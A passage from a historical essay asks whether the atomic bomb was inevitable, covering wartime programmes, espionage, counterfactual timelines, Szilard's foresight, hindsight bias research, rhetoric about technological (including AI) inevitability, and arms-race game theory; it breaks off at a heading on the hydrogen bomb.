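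Success was uncertain even after the project was funded. A 2008 magazine article republished by HistoryNet argues that it was "far from inevitable" that either bomb would be ready by 1945. Ord doubts that the implosion bomb would have been finished in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He also suggests that the Americans were lucky to have begun considering implosion before they discovered that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb. Otherwise, they might have given up on plutonium. They would still have had the uranium bomb, whose design was simple, so a failure of implosion alone would not have prevented the attack on Hiroshima.

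### Whether Germany was a real alternative

Germany is the obvious candidate to have built a bomb if the United States had not. Ord considers the threat serious because Germany committed itself early and had enough industry. He says it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. Popp and colleagues' figures do not support that comparison, since the V-2 cost about two billion marks and the bomb about two billion dollars, and a dollar was worth 2.5 marks. But they think the burden on the two economies was similar, so Germany could probably have paid for part of a bomb programme.

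They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using nearly 1% of America's electricity. A German copy of the plant would have taken about 3% of the country's smaller supply, and Allied aircraft would have tried to bomb it. Germany might just have been able to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun an all-out effort by the middle of 1940.

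That effort would have had to be large. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. A 100-megawatt reactor would need 80 days to make that much. The first American heavy-water reactor held 6,300 kilograms of heavy water and ran at 0.3 megawatts, so it would have needed 73 years. Germany's last reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, used only about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water and never reached a self-sustaining reaction.

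According to Popp and colleagues, however, Germany most lacked a calculation like the one Frisch and Peierls made in a few days. German physicists were capable of it, but nobody did it and no official asked for it. Without it, the government had no basis for a decision, and the project remained a study of nuclear energy on a budget of about 10 million marks. The historian Mark Walker partly disagrees. He thinks the scientists did as much as they could with their resources, although the state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

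On both views, nobody in Germany started the kind of programme that could have produced a bomb. The record is therefore closer to five research programmes, one of which became a full-scale attempt to build a weapon during the war, than to five attempts and four failures. This makes the low success rate weaker evidence that the bomb was difficult to build. But the German case also counts against P1, because it shows that capable people who know the necessary physics may not take an easy step that would show them a weapon is within reach.

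The war may have discouraged the Germans from building an atomic bomb. Wellerstein notes that in 1941 and 1942, when they would have had to decide whether to build one, they were doing well and saw no need for a new weapon. The Americans were far from the bombing, could spare the workers, and mistakenly feared that Germany was ahead.

### The mistakes

Several programmes lost years over steps that were not especially difficult. Ord's examples suggest that an unchecked mistake could delay a programme as much as a hard problem could.

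Graphite is the most famous and most disputed example. British and German scientists both found that it absorbed too many neutrons to be a good moderator. The Americans later corrected the British, but the Germans relied on heavy water, most of it from a single plant in occupied Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord attributes the German choice to a mistaken measurement, perhaps caused by impurities. Popp and colleagues cite recent work showing that the measurement was correct for the graphite available in Germany, which was less pure than the American kind, and they think heavy water was therefore the right choice. Wellerstein says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that the Americans got equally bad results at first but traced them to boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons, and had manufacturers remove it. On his account, the Germans read their instruments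 correctly but made the mistake of not looking further for a cause.

Soviet scientists knew that graphite was a good moderator and published this in 1940. But they considered only reactors in which the uranium was evenly mixed with the moderator, and these need uranium with extra uranium-235. In July 1939 Szilard had realized that lumps of natural uranium, spaced in a regular lattice, would work better. The Soviet team learned from spies in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and almost immediately found the lattice for themselves. The Germans mostly used layers and did not test a lattice until February 1945.

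It is harder to judge whether centrifuges could have worked in the 1940s. American and Soviet engineers tried them during the war and gave up. After the war, small teams made them work, and centrifuges became about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. Ord, following Scott Kemp, a professor of nuclear science and engineering, thinks they could have worked in the 1940s with only minor improvements. Popp and colleagues, writing about Germany, say that success took many years of research on materials. If Ord is right, there was a much cheaper route to the bomb, and a country without America's wealth might have been able to take it.

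These mistakes are evidence that the bomb's timing could have been different, but most of them were also connected to secrecy. In peacetime, a physicist in Paris or Chicago would probably have published a better graphite measurement, and readers elsewhere would have tried again. Publication did not always help, since the Germans apparently overlooked the Soviet paper on graphite. Still, isolated programmes probably made more lasting errors than an open scientific community would have.

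### Why the later bombs are not independent evidence

Four more countries tested atomic bombs within twenty years of the first test. Each of the four started with knowledge that the Americans had lacked, so their success is weaker evidence for P1 than five independent inventions would be.

| Country | First test | What it had to build on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | British calculations and scientists |
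| Soviet Union | 1949 | Detailed American designs from spies |
| Britain | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory |
| France | 1960 | Scientists who had worked on the wartime project in Canada |
| China | 1964 | Soviet technical help in the late 1950s |

The most valuable thing governments learned from Hiroshima was that a bomb would work. Ord compares a government's position before Hiroshima to that of a bidder in an auction where even the losers have to pay, because it could spend a fortune and get nothing. Suppose a bomb is worth V to a government, costs C, and has a probability p of working in time. The project is worth funding only if p × V is greater than C. A government that thinks p is 10% will pay only if the bomb is worth more than ten times its cost. If p is close to 100%, the bomb only has to be worth slightly more than it costs. Hiroshima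 therefore made the project attractive to governments that would have refused it before.

The Soviet Union reacted in this way, enormously expanding its small wartime programme straight after Hiroshima. Captured German physicists heard the news at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence had hidden microphones. Werner Heisenberg, the most eminent of them, at first refused to believe it. But Wellerstein recounts that Heisenberg was soon ready to lecture the others on how the Americans had built the bomb, using little more than the news reports and what he already knew. The Germans had known most of the necessary physics for years, but only the Americans' success led them to work this out.

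The Soviet Union also had excellent spies. John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, perhaps slightly before American scientists saw it. In 1943 the Soviet programme learned from espionage that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, and in 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs sent a detailed description of the implosion design from Los Alamos. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typewritten pages in total.

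Estimates of the time this saved usually range from one to two years, though Wellerstein is not sure it saved much. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, trusted neither the spies nor his own scientists. He had separate teams work on the same problem and repeat the American experiments. A shortage of uranium may have been a greater obstacle. Soviet ore contained less than 1% uranium, while the richest ore from the Belgian Congo contained 60% or more. The Soviet Union used forced labour to make up the difference.

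If Wellerstein is right, the Soviet bomb is better evidence that other countries could build one, because its makers relied less on stolen information. It still isn't evidence that the Soviet Union would have paid to build one in the 1940s if there had been no American bomb. In the earlier model of competing teams, the gap between the first success and the second shrinks when the second team learns from the first. So we can't infer from the four years between the American and Soviet tests how long it would have taken for someone else to build a bomb if the United States had done nothing.

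The American government revealed more when it published the Smyth Report on 12 August 1945, three days after Nagasaki. Groves wanted the report to make clear to scientists what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret. It described isotope separation, reactors and the production of plutonium, but left out implosion. A later edition omitted a sentence about a problem that could shut reactors down. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and realised from the deletion that the problem was important.

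Britain is the country most likely to have built a bomb independently of the United States. Its scientists concluded that a bomb was practical four years before anyone had made one, and before the Americans took the idea seriously, but Britain lacked the industry to build one during the war. If it had never joined the American project, it might well have built a bomb in the 1950s, though without the experience its scientists gained at Los Alamos and without proof that a bomb would work.

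### If there had been no world war

People who imagine history without the Manhattan Project differ in what else they change. In *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak keeps the rest of the 1940s as it was. He thinks the bomb would have come several years later, and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. In *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project*, Matthew Yglesias also removes the war. He supposes that the German government of 1930 ended the Depression with a stimulus, so Hitler never came to power.

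In Yglesias's version, few scientists flee Europe, and nobody asks a government for large sums after the first fission experiments. Universities build research reactors over many years, and engineers look for ways to generate cheap electricity with them. Military uses come later, just as tanks came after the petrol engine. He acknowledges that this is speculative and gives no date for a bomb.

Barak argues that the cost of a new technology falls exponentially, so that over time the technology goes from impossible to inevitable. Much of what the United States spent on the bomb went toward building it sooner. Whenever the project's leaders had several possible methods, they tried all of them at once. Countries that started after the war spent much less.

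As a rough estimate, if a bomb costs C today and the cost halves every h years, a government willing to pay only B must wait h × log₂(C/B) years. The table sets C at $1.83 billion, the cost of the American programme. Its last row sets B at $15 million, the amount the United States spent during its three years of half-hearted research.

| What the government would pay | Wait if the cost halves every 3 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
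|---|---|---|---|
| $915 million | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| $183 million | 10 years | 17 years | 33 years |
| $15 million | 21 years | 35 years | 69 years |

Barak expects a delay of several years, which fits a government that wanted the bomb almost as much as the United States did in 1942. A government that regarded it as speculative research might have waited for decades. Nobody knows how fast the cost would have fallen, and it would have fallen only if someone had been doing related work.

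Navies would probably have paid for some of that work. According to Popp and colleagues, the German navy was the only branch of the armed forces interested in the uranium project, because it wanted reactors to power ships and submarines. Yglesias notes that the most common kind of reactor today began as a submarine engine, and that the reactor in America's first nuclear power station was originally meant for an aircraft carrier. A submarine that can stay underwater for months would be useful even without a world war. Power companies and universities might have paid for other reactors.

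Reactors like these would have made a bomb much cheaper. They produce plutonium as they run, although operators who want it for weapons have to remove the fuel early, after about 100 days in the wartime American reactors. Those reactors and the chemical plants that extracted the plutonium had cost $390 million by the end of 1945, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos had cost $74 million. A government that already had suitable reactors would have needed only the chemical plants and a weapons laboratory. Yglesias's peaceful route could therefore lead to the outcome Barak expects, though later than Barak suggests, with several countries able to build a bomb at a modest price.

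The physics might have moved faster without Hitler. About half of the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 emigrated, and in Yglesias's scenario most of them would have stayed and kept publishing. Szilard would have had less reason to ask for secrecy, so the idea of a fast-neutron bomb might have appeared in an ordinary journal, where every government could have read it.

Some rivalries between countries would have existed even without the world war. Japan invaded China in 1937, and the Soviet programme began in 1939, before Germany attacked and slowed it down. So a government might still have started a weapons programme out of fear of a neighbour, perhaps after noticing how much plutonium the neighbour's reactors were making. A first bomb in the 1950s or 1960s seems a reasonable guess, but a very uncertain one, because a government would have had to commit the money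 without a war or proof that the weapon worked.

### How the five claims fare

Someone would very probably have built an atomic bomb eventually. The physics was widely known by 1940, there were several routes to a weapon, and peacetime reactors would have lowered the cost. Like Bostrom's conjecture, this conclusion assumes that research continues.

The date was much less certain. Without the war or the British report, the bomb would probably have come years later. But if Fermi's team had understood its 1934 experiment, governments would have known about fission five years before the war. The American programme could also have finished earlier if it had received substantial funding in 1939.

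Physics constrained the bomb's form more tightly than the steam engine's. A bomb needed uranium-235, plutonium or one of very few alternatives, and the first five nuclear powers all used implosion in their first tests. The ways of obtaining the material varied more, and so did the cost, which affected who could afford a bomb. The bomb has not come into wide use. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945.

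Physicists who withdrew one at a time could not have stopped the bomb. The American government could have prevented it, at least in 1945, because no other country's programme was close. Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, argues that the government had a chance to do so in December 1944, when it was clear that Germany had no viable bomb project. The United States instead sped up its programme so that it could use the bombs before the war ended. Makhijani thinks this decision ended the chance of a future without nuclear weapons.

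He may be right that a pause would have left other outcomes possible, since governments would have entered 1946 without proof that a bomb worked. But the Soviet Union already had a programme and knew a good deal about the American one. To prevent the bomb permanently, the United States would have needed an agreement with Stalin and probably a way to check that he kept it. Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before its use, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill rejected the idea in 1944, so nobody found out whether the governments could have stopped together.

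## How inventions come to look inevitable, before and after the event

The atomic bomb's arrival looks less like an accident of the war if informed people saw it coming decades ahead. A few people did foresee something like it, but they got many of the details wrong, and physicists who disagreed with them had good reasons at the time.

### A novel, a speech and a street in London

In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a scientist learns to release the energy of atoms in 1933, and in the 1950s countries at war drop atomic bombs on each other's cities. Wells had read the chemist Frederick Soddy on radioactivity and knew that radium gives off a lot of energy very slowly. As AI Impacts notes in *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), his bombs are quite unlike real ones. They are small and burn indefinitely, which leaves old battlefields uninhabitable. Wells also imagined that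 the survivors would set up a world government.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A proton that hits a nucleus can release more energy than it carried, but nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged. Nearly all the protons therefore missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. Rutherford was right about this method, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less certain in private and had advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

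Szilard, who had fled Germany that year, read about the speech in *The Times* on 12 September. He later said he was crossing a London street when he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Wellerstein notes on his blog Restricted Data that the exact timing is disputed. Szilard had read Wells's novel the year before, and later said the book was why he wanted to keep the idea secret.

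### What the patent contained

Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission. He knew of no element that behaved as he needed. In his main example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and releases a single neutron, which a beryllium nucleus absorbs before releasing another pair. Each step leads to exactly one more, so this chain cannot grow into an explosion. It also relied on paired neutrons, which nobody had observed. Szilard suggested that beryllium might instead release two separate neutrons for each one it absorbed, which would make the chain grow exponentially, but that reaction uses up energy. He named uranium and thorium as candidates in a passage he removed from the application, though he did not expect their nuclei to split.

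Wellerstein concludes that the patent describes neither a bomb nor a workable reactor, and that an official in 1934 could reasonably have ignored it. AI Impacts quotes a study in which the researcher Katja Grace writes that Szilard's amendments to the application covered critical mass and the potential for explosives. These accounts are compatible, because Szilard could say what would happen in a large enough mass of the right material without knowing whether such a material existed. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that he finds Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary".

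The War Office refused to keep Szilard's patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, interprets the patent as an attempt to control how others used the idea. Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly hoped a secret patent would interest the British government enough to pay for research, but the government did not fund it.

### The attempt to stop publication

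In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought that secrecy was alien to science and that his chain reaction would not work. After the discovery of fission he tried again from New York, where he had no job. Weart reports that Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

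The attempt failed within about two months in 1939:

- 2 February: Szilard writes to Joliot-Curie in Paris about secrecy and promises to cable if the Americans agree on anything. Weeks pass without a cable.
- Mid-March: Fermi's and Szilard's experiments show that fission releases neutrons. They send papers to a journal and then ask it to delay printing. Joliot-Curie's team publishes the same finding.
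- 31 March: Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cables Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them back.
- Early April: Two prominent British physicists and a rival American group promise to co-operate. The French reply that the plan is reasonable but too late, because an American news service reported similar work in February.
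- 7 April: Joliot-Curie decides to publish and sends off an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. It appears on 22 April.

The news report described the neutrons that uranium gives off some seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The French gave up on secrecy partly because of this journalist's mistake. Joliot-Curie also believed in open science, needed money for research on nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him. Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success", which may be too generous, because even if the French had agreed, copies of the papers would have circulated among laboratories in four or five countries, and German physicists already knew about fission.

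Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard held back his own calculations for a reactor. Fermi was furious when Szilard asked him not to publish his measurement of how few neutrons graphite absorbs, but he kept it secret after a senior colleague asked him to. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper predicting that reactors would make what is now called plutonium. In June the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send him papers on fission before printing them, but he was slightly too late to stop the American paper that helped von Weizsäcker correct his mistake about plutonium. The scientists who wrote it had not noticed that their work was relevant to fission.

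### What Szilard's foresight achieved

In a 2015 study published by MIRI, an institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, Grace examined whether Szilard had predicted nuclear weapons and reduced the danger from them. According to MIRI's summary, Szilard foresaw nuclear chain reactions, bombs thousands of times more powerful than any then in use, and that these weapons might be critical in the conflict with Germany. The first two predictions were correct, but the third was borne out only indirectly, because fear of a German bomb drove the American programme but Germany surrendered before anyone had one.

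According to the summary, the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor drew the military's attention to it. The campaign against publication did keep many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German project, but even this may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

Szilard does not seem to have thought the date of the bomb was fixed. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says he was later glad he had not started looking for a chain reaction in Britain, because his work might have helped Germany build the bomb first.

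Szilard was a trained physicist and was not certain his idea would work, though people often tell the story as a lesson about experts, in which an outsider was certain of something Rutherford thought impossible. Szilard told the British government that the chance of an extremely powerful explosive was small but real. He later recalled a conversation in 1939 in which Fermi told another physicist, Isidor Rabi, that the chance of a chain reaction in uranium was about 10%. If Szilard remembered this correctly, he and Fermi disagreed mostly about how to act on a 10% chance.

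Szilard is famous partly because he turned out to be right. Suppose a thousand outsiders each make a prediction that the experts reject, and ten of the predictions come true. If people remember all ten successes but only ten of the 990 failures, outsiders will seem to be right half the time, when they are right 1% of the time.

It is also easier to foresee an invention than its effects. In *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, dynomight collects the hopes of several inventors. Richard Gatling thought that his rapid-fire gun would make large armies unnecessary, and Alfred Nobel wanted a weapon so destructive that it would make war impossible. Szilard's prediction was more accurate. In June 1945 he co-signed a report warning that the American monopoly on the bomb would last only a few years, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

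### Expected inventions that failed

American military planners began work on nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. A bomber that ran on a reactor could in principle stay in the air for days or weeks without refuelling. In 1948 a panel of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged that such an aircraft was feasible but would take about fifteen years and a billion dollars. Engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground and flew a bomber carrying a small reactor that did not power it. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was already testing a nuclear bomber in flight.

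In 1961 President Kennedy cancelled the programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, after fifteen years and about a billion dollars, because a useful aircraft still seemed a long way off. The crew needed very heavy shielding, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material. Long-range missiles and mid-air refuelling had also removed most of the need for such an aircraft.

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosives, such as digging harbours and canals. The physicist Edward Teller was its most prominent supporter. A 1962 test in Nevada left a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep, but it also spread fallout over several states. The Commission dropped a plan to blast a harbour on the Alaskan coast after Alaskans and scientists opposed it. A 1963 treaty banned explosions that sent radioactive debris across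 a border. In 1970 an official commission on a new canal through Central America advised against relying on nuclear explosives. The government ended Plowshare in 1977, after 27 tests and about $770 million in spending.

Supersonic travel came closest to succeeding. In the 1960s governments, airlines and manufacturers expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance routes. Boeing designed its 747 so that it could easily carry freight once passengers had moved to faster planes. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, at an estimated cost of £150–170 million, and spent more than £1 billion. Airlines took out options on more than 70 aircraft, but only the British and French national carriers bought any, and they flew seven each. The US Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, after about $1 billion had been spent. Concorde's sonic boom made it unwelcome over land,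 and it burned so much fuel that few routes were profitable. It retired in 2003, three years after a crash near Paris killed 113 people.

Physics did not rule out any of these technologies. The forecasters were mostly wrong about safety, cost and what else would be available by the time the technology was ready. Fear of a Soviet lead, the kind of motive P3 relies on, helped keep the nuclear aircraft funded but could not make it worth having. The three cases are evidence against the second and fourth claims about inevitability, which concern timing and wide use. They are little evidence against the first, because someone may yet build a successful supersonic airliner. They also cannot show how often confident forecasts fail, because they were chosen as examples of failure.

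### Creeping determinism

Hindsight bias makes successful inventions look more predictable than failed ones. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, republished 2003), Fischhoff used "creeping determinism" to mean the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. Each of the four other groups read an extra sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. All five groups then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. The table gives the averages for one set of 100 students.

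| Outcome of the war | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Other students read about a near-riot in Atlanta or about patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Reading the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. The passage on the Gurkha war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

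In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The probabilities they gave that outcome still rose by 9.2 points on average. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and those who had read an outcome guessed probabilities 8.7 points higher for it. People apparently could not set aside what they had just learned, even when they tried.

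Some change in judgement after learning an outcome can be reasonable. In Fischhoff's example, someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four such wars should raise the chance of a Gurkha victory after they win the fifth war. But this reasoning doesn't justify the shift in the second and third experiments, which asked what people would have thought without knowing the outcome. Despite the name Fischhoff chose for the effect, learning the outcome made it seem more likely but rarely inevitable. In the first experiment, only about 2% of the students who read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

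Later tests mostly support the finding, though the effect seems moderate. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, this means about 73% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who does not. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a smaller average effect, of about 0.39. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, also lists two recent attempts that failed, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025).

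### Steam and the bomb in hindsight

Histories of the steam engine usually go from Torricelli to Guericke, Papin, Savery and Newcomen, because that line of work led to a working engine. In 1690 nobody could have known which line would succeed. Huygens's gunpowder piston and the steam turbines for turning roasting spits may have looked just as promising, though they now seem like curiosities. Hindsight can also make the absence of an invention look inevitable. Once people know that Rome had no steam engine, its lack of cannon and deep coal mines seems decisive, and its skill in hydraulics and metalwork seems less relevant. If a Roman had built a steam engine, historians would probably emphasize Roman hydraulics instead.

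Hindsight about the bomb makes Rutherford look foolish and Szilard look surer than he was. Wellerstein says Szilard's patent seems visionary only if readers "filter out all of the wrong and confused parts". He gives another example from late 1942, when Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, predicted that bomb production would start around the end of 1944 and that the project would cost $400 million. Bush's timing looks good in hindsight because the first test came in July 1945, but Wellerstein calls the near-match something of a coincidence. The project cost more than four times Bush's estimate and did not go as he had planned.

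Fischhoff's results give a rough idea of how large the distortion might be. On average, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose a historian who knows about Hiroshima thinks the bomb had a 60% chance of being ready by August 1945. Those are odds of 3 to 2. Halving them gives 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. An estimate of 90% would fall only to 82%.

Fischhoff's students were reading about events they had never heard of, so the bias he measured can't serve as an exact correction for historians. It does suggest hindsight matters most for close calls, such as whether the bomb would be ready before the war ended. A bias of this size could not by itself explain why people are so confident that someone would have built a bomb eventually.

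### Inevitability as a way of speaking

People also call technologies inevitable before they exist, when there is no outcome to bias anyone. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff calls this habit "inevitabilism". Between 2012 and 2015 she interviewed 52 data scientists and specialists in internet-connected devices, and asked them why so many people said that computers would inevitably be everywhere. Nearly all thought such claims served commercial interests. Zuboff objects that inevitabilism makes companies' decisions look like facts of nature, which nobody has to defend.

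Paul Leonardi, who studies technology in organisations, found the same habit among managers. In a 2004 paper, he and Michele Jackson examined how company leaders talked about mergers, including the one between the American telephone companies US West and Qwest. The leaders presented the mergers as unavoidable because of new technology. Leonardi and Jackson call this discursive closure, meaning that people stop discussing a question because it no longer seems open. In a 2008 paper, Leonardi argued that managers can use this kind of talk to push through changes whose results are not settled. If employees believe that a new system determines how they work, they are less likely to ask whether managers could have organised the work differently.

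In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 distinguishes three messages that people conflate when they call AI inevitable: that nobody can stop it, that nobody should stop it, and that everyone should adopt and extend it as fast as possible. Only the first is a prediction, and it does not imply the other two. Nobody can prevent death, for example, but few people conclude that the world should have more of it.

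Defenders of inevitability can reply that a speaker's interest does not make a claim false. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain may be right. But the interest does weaken the statement as evidence. If a company would call its product inevitable whether or not it was, its statement is not evidence either way, and listeners have to examine its reasons. The same is true of critics who would call any technology avoidable because they want to regulate it.

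Calling an invention inevitable can also help to bring it about. jodi7768 argues that AI companies need investors to believe in inevitability, because without their money the companies would have less computing power and energy to build the technology. If this is right, advanced AI is not inevitable in the fifth sense, since investors could change their minds and stop funding it. They could achieve a lot by withdrawing together, but an investor who doubts the claim may still expect everyone else to go on believing it, and withdrawing alone would then achieve very little.

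## The argument that a rival will build it anyway

Like the doubting investor, a government that dislikes a weapon may see no point in holding back alone. It also has more to lose, because a rival with a monopoly on the weapon might conquer or blackmail its neighbours. P3 turns this into a general rule, that rivals cannot afford to forgo an invention that gives a decisive advantage. As a reason for one government to build one weapon, the rule depends on five claims:

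- A rival exists.
- The rival is able to build the weapon.
- The rival intends to build it.
- Threats, bargaining and sabotage will not stop the rival.
- The rival would do more harm with the weapon than the government itself would.

If a government gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, it should put the chance that all five are true at about 33%. That chance can still justify an expensive programme if a rival's monopoly would be a catastrophe. But the government also has to count the harm it would do by building the weapon if no rival was trying to build one.

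### When building is the best choice

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to build a weapon without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's first and B's second.

| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| A holds back | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and B can reason the same way. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help, because each state gains by breaking it.

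The result changes if each state can check on the other. Suppose that both agree to hold back, and that each has a chance d of catching a cheat early enough to build its own weapon by the same date. A cheat then gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, which averages 4 − 3d. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating pays only if d is below one-third. With a 90% chance of detection, the values are:

| | B builds | B holds back unless it catches A |
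|---|---|---|
| A builds | 1, 1 | 1.3, 0.9 |
| A holds back unless it catches B | 0.9, 1.3 | 3, 3 |

If A expects B to hold back, A now does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual building is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to build gets 1 by starting at once and 0.9 by waiting. The outcome therefore depends on what each state expects of the other. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival's chance of holding back is above (1 − d)/(2d), which is 6% when d is 90% and 50% when d is 50%. With good verification, even two states that hardly trust each other can both do better by waiting.

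Restraint can be stable even without verification if the weapon adds little to what each state already has. Suppose a state gets only 2 from being the only one with the weapon, and its rival also gets 2 because it can defend itself by other means. Each state then does better by holding back, whatever the other does. So P3 is strongest for weapons that give a large advantage and that a rival could finish before anyone noticed.

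### The race with Germany

Szilard pressed for an American bomb because he thought Hitler might get one first, and many of the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project shared that fear. But in June 1942 the country's leaders in Germany decided against a full-scale programme. German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which seemed too long to affect the war, and the labour and raw materials were needed for other weapons.

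General Groves took over the American programme three months later. The United States had spent less than 1% of the programme's eventual cost by then, so it did almost all of its work after Germany had decided not to compete. Germany was a real rival and might just have been able to build a bomb, but the claim that it intended to try was false.

The Allies could not have known this in 1942. German scientists had discovered fission, and even a small chance that Hitler would have the only atomic bombs was a strong reason to start. That reason became weaker in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, Groves presumably passed this on to James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists on the project, who told the Polish physicist Joseph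 Rotblat.

Rotblat had come to Los Alamos to help deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls a dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The historian Barton Bernstein has questioned Rotblat's memory of this, and Andrew Brown has suggested that Groves may have been testing Rotblat's loyalty. Rotblat stayed on after the dinner because, as he explained in remarks quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up long before, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

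Security officers showed Chadwick a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Their chief soon conceded that the file was worthless, but he still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

In *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat asked others why they had stayed. Most often, they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most of his colleagues had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

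None of these reasons is about a rival's bomb. CERN Courier notes that people at Los Alamos generally knew Japan lacked the resources to make one. Fear of a rival helps explain why the United States started the project, but not why so many scientists stayed after that fear had gone.

American planners made a similar mistake about missiles. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, an official panel warned President Eisenhower of a "missile gap". The Air Force and CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research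 institute that advised the Air Force, later wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that he and his colleagues had been countering an illusory threat.

These two cases show that intelligent people with access to secrets can badly misjudge a rival. They don't show how often this happens, because a list of mistakes leaves out the races that both sides were in fact running. The hydrogen bomb is a harder case for critics of P3 because the rival was real.

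### The hydrogen bomb

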